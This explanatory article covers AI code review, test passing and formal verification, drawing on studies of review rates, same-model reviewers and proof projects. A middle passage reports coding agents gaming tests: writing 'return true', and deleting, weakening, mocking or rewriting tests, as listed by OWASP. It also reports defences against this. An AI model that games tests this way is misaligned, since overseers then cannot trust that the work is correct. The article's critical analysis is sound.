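He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, but the number of people reviewing code grew by only half while the number of pull requests tripled. AI took over much of the reviewing:

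| | Before the target was set | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

About half of all pull requests had a human approval without any comment, and this share barely changed, while human reviews with comments became rarer. Some of the approvals without comments must have come from people who read the code and found nothing wrong, but others were probably a formality that an AI reviewer could replace with little loss.

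The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. Reverts are a reasonable sign of serious, obvious failures, because a team that has just broken its product will often restore the previous version first. If AI reviewers had been letting through many more such failures, the share would probably have risen. He and colleagues therefore see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

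Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and even then it is often easier to correct the code than to undo the change. For example, a developer who discovered in July that a date filter added in April had caused an error in the March report would change one comparison and call it a bug fix, rather than revert the filter.

The share of changes that fail can also drop while the number of failures rises. In estimates by He and colleagues, heavier AI use was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that used to make 100 changes and revert two would now make 180 and revert about three. Its revert rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but its users would experience more failures.

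Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, growing faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes corrected old faults or faults in new AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

Some problems also develop too slowly to show up in a revert rate. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied patterns already in OpenAI's project, including poor ones, and that the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. The team later wrote rules for the code and had agents enforce them, but they don't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

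The company also introduced AI review for nearly everyone at about the same time, so He and colleagues couldn't compare similar teams with and without it. Better models, tests or the remaining human reviewers may have kept the revert rate down. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. AI reviewers can't make that decision for a company, because it depends on how much harm the company is willing to risk.

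### What developers do with AI comments

AI reviewers find things that developers consider worth acting on. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex had left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. Of the 53,086 comments usable for this question, people acted on 37,512, or 71%. In one case, an agent pointed out that a command requested administrator rights it didn't need, and the developer removed them.

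The 71% probably overestimates how many comments were right. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or reported fixing the problem, but GitHub lets people mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code. They also cite earlier work by Goldman and colleagues in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved.

Developers were most likely to act on comments that included replacement code, and less likely to act on long or complex ones. Replacement code makes a comment clearer and easier to accept, so those comments weren't necessarily more accurate. When developers discussed a comment but left it unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that they had designed the code that way on purpose. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments had any reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

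A person still has to decide whether a review comment is right and whether something odd in the code is intentional. For example, an AI reviewer might flag the extra time-zone menu in the date-filter pull request, but it can't determine whether the programmer wants the menu unless she has said so somewhere.

These figures also don't measure how many defects the AI reviewers missed. Suppose a reviewer leaves ten comments on code with 40 defects, and each comment correctly identifies a different defect. Developers could act on every comment, and 30 defects would remain. To measure what a reviewer misses, researchers need code whose defects they already know, as in the experiments that planted errors for people to find.

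### When the writer and reviewer share a mistake

A second reviewer helps most when it catches defects that the first one misses. Suppose code contains 100 defects and each of two AI reviewers misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, the second will catch about 16 of the 20 that the first missed, leaving about four.

Now suppose both reviewers run on a model that can't recognise 15 of the defects at all, and each also misses five of the other 85 by chance. Each still misses 20 in total, but about 15 now get past both, because neither can recognise those 15. A third copy of the reviewer would hardly help. A team that assumed the reviewers were independent would expect four defects to remain, when there would be about 15.

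The problem may be worse when the same model wrote the code. If it treated "31 March" as the first instant of that day when writing the filter, it may well approve the comparison when reviewing the code. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests using several independent agents, possibly on different models, and requiring them all to approve a change. This should catch more errors, but it would also block more correct code, since a false alarm from any one reviewer would be enough to stop a change.

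Using different models also won't help if they all lack the same information. The programmer's issue didn't say whether to include the last day, so two unrelated models could both accept a filter that leaves it out. The automated checkers of agents' actions often missed limits that nobody had written down. Someone who knows what the programmer intended has to supply the missing requirement.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified about 2.8 million agent-written pull requests in public projects from January 2024 to April 2026 and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them (8.8%). In about five out of six of those, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Almost all AI reviews of Copilot's pull requests came from Copilot, while almost all AI reviews of Claude Code's and Cursor's came from other products. The real number of AI reviews is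 higher, because they could only detect tools that leave a recognisable signature.

AI review products don't seem to comment less on their own code. Three of the four products with enough data left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own work than on other products' work, although a few pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference. But the number of comments doesn't show how many errors a reviewer missed, and the pull requests may have differed. Reviews by the same product also don't always involve the same model, since one product can offer several models and two products can run on the same one.

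Nobody appears to have measured how often a coding agent and a reviewer on the same model miss the same defects in real pull requests, so any estimate of how much protection a second model provides is a guess. Researchers could measure this by collecting code with known errors from several models and having each model review all of it. If models missed more of their own errors than other models did, companies would have a good reason to pay for a reviewer that runs on a different model.

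### What passing tests establish

A passing test shows that the code gives the expected result for a particular input. It doesn't cover other inputs, and the expected result may be wrong. A test of the date filter might check that it includes an order from 15 March and excludes one from 2 April. The faulty code passes both checks. It would fail a test with an order placed at six in the evening on 31 March, if whoever wrote the test expected the filter to include it.

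Agents can also pass tests without solving the problem. McCarthy says StrongDM's agents took shortcuts such as writing "return true", which makes a function give the result "yes" for every input. If every test of the date filter used an order inside the range, a function that accepted all orders would pass.

OWASP warns about several other ways in which agents get tests to pass:

- They delete a failing test.
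- They weaken it, for instance by checking that there is some total instead of checking that the total is correct.
- They replace the part of the program that the test should exercise with a stand-in that always behaves well.
- They change the expected result to match the faulty code.

OWASP recommends automatic warnings when an agent removes tests or reduces the number of checks in them, and human review of every change an agent makes to a test. Reviewing these changes is a good use of a person's time, because a deleted test is easy to spot and a team can ask the author to justify it. But the warnings won't catch new tests that were wrong from the start.

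StrongDM's team instead writes "scenarios", which describe what a user does from beginning to end. It often stores them outside the project so that agents can't tailor the code to the tests or change the tests to match the code. A language model then judges what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user. The team built imitations of products such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disrupting the real services.

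This should make cheating harder, but McCarthy gives no figures for how many defects still reach users. The model that judges the runs can be wrong, and software that works with an imitation of Jira might fail with the real one. The scenarios also have to include the right cases. A scenario in which a manager checks the total for March would catch the date error only if it included an order placed late on March 31 and the judge knew the correct total.

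People therefore still have to decide which situations matter and what should happen in them. Lopopolo says that at OpenAI, where agents write both the product and its tests, people still set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria, and validate the outcomes.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification can cover every input that a specification allows, including ones nobody thought to test. The specification states mathematically what the program must do. A person or an AI model writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies each step. The checker follows fixed logical rules instead of using a language model, so it isn't prone to the same errors as a model that wrote the proof.

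Experts used to need years to write such proofs, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the method worked roughly as follows:

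1. The researchers started with a library's existing fuzz test, a small program that passes input to part of the library.
2. Software converted the fuzz test into a formal specification.
3. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program met the specification for every input of up to 64 megabytes.
4. A proof system called Rocq checked it.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, but nobody needs to read them because the checker verifies them. While trying to write the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overrun the memory set aside for them.

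EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 compiled fuzz-test programs across the 123 libraries exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume that the programs run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

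This is a much stronger result than passing any number of fuzz tests. But it doesn't cover other ways of using the libraries, larger inputs, or differences between the model and a real computer. It also doesn't prove that the libraries give correct answers. The date filter could be proved to have the same property and still leave out every order from the afternoon of 31 March, because leaving them out wouldn't make it crash.

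A different specification could rule out that error. For a March report, the filter should include an order placed at time *t* exactly when

start of 1 March ≤ *t* < start of 1 April

But an agent that misunderstood the end date might write this instead:

start of 1 March ≤ *t* ≤ start of 31 March

The faulty code meets the second specification, so a proof checker would accept a valid proof that it does. Even the first version leaves a company with offices in London and Tokyo to decide which office's time zone sets the start of the day.

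In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work, but their argument doesn't depend on that. Their example comes from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. He reported that he had a model describe the code of another Anthropic product in a formal language, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show that the code is correct. A formal description can also differ from the program that people run. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by working on the compiled code.

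Specifications are easiest to judge when they are short or already exist. "The program never crashes on inputs of this size" is far quicker to check than thousands of machine instructions. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the format's published standard. Most business software has no such standard, so someone has to decide what it should do and then check whether the formal statement matches that decision.

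Programmers may not be very good at this. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, they missed about half of the incorrect assertions, and an assertion is a very short specification. Showing people what a specification implies in particular cases would probably help. The sales manager may not be able to read the inequalities above, but she can say whether an order placed at six in the evening on 31 March belongs in her March report.
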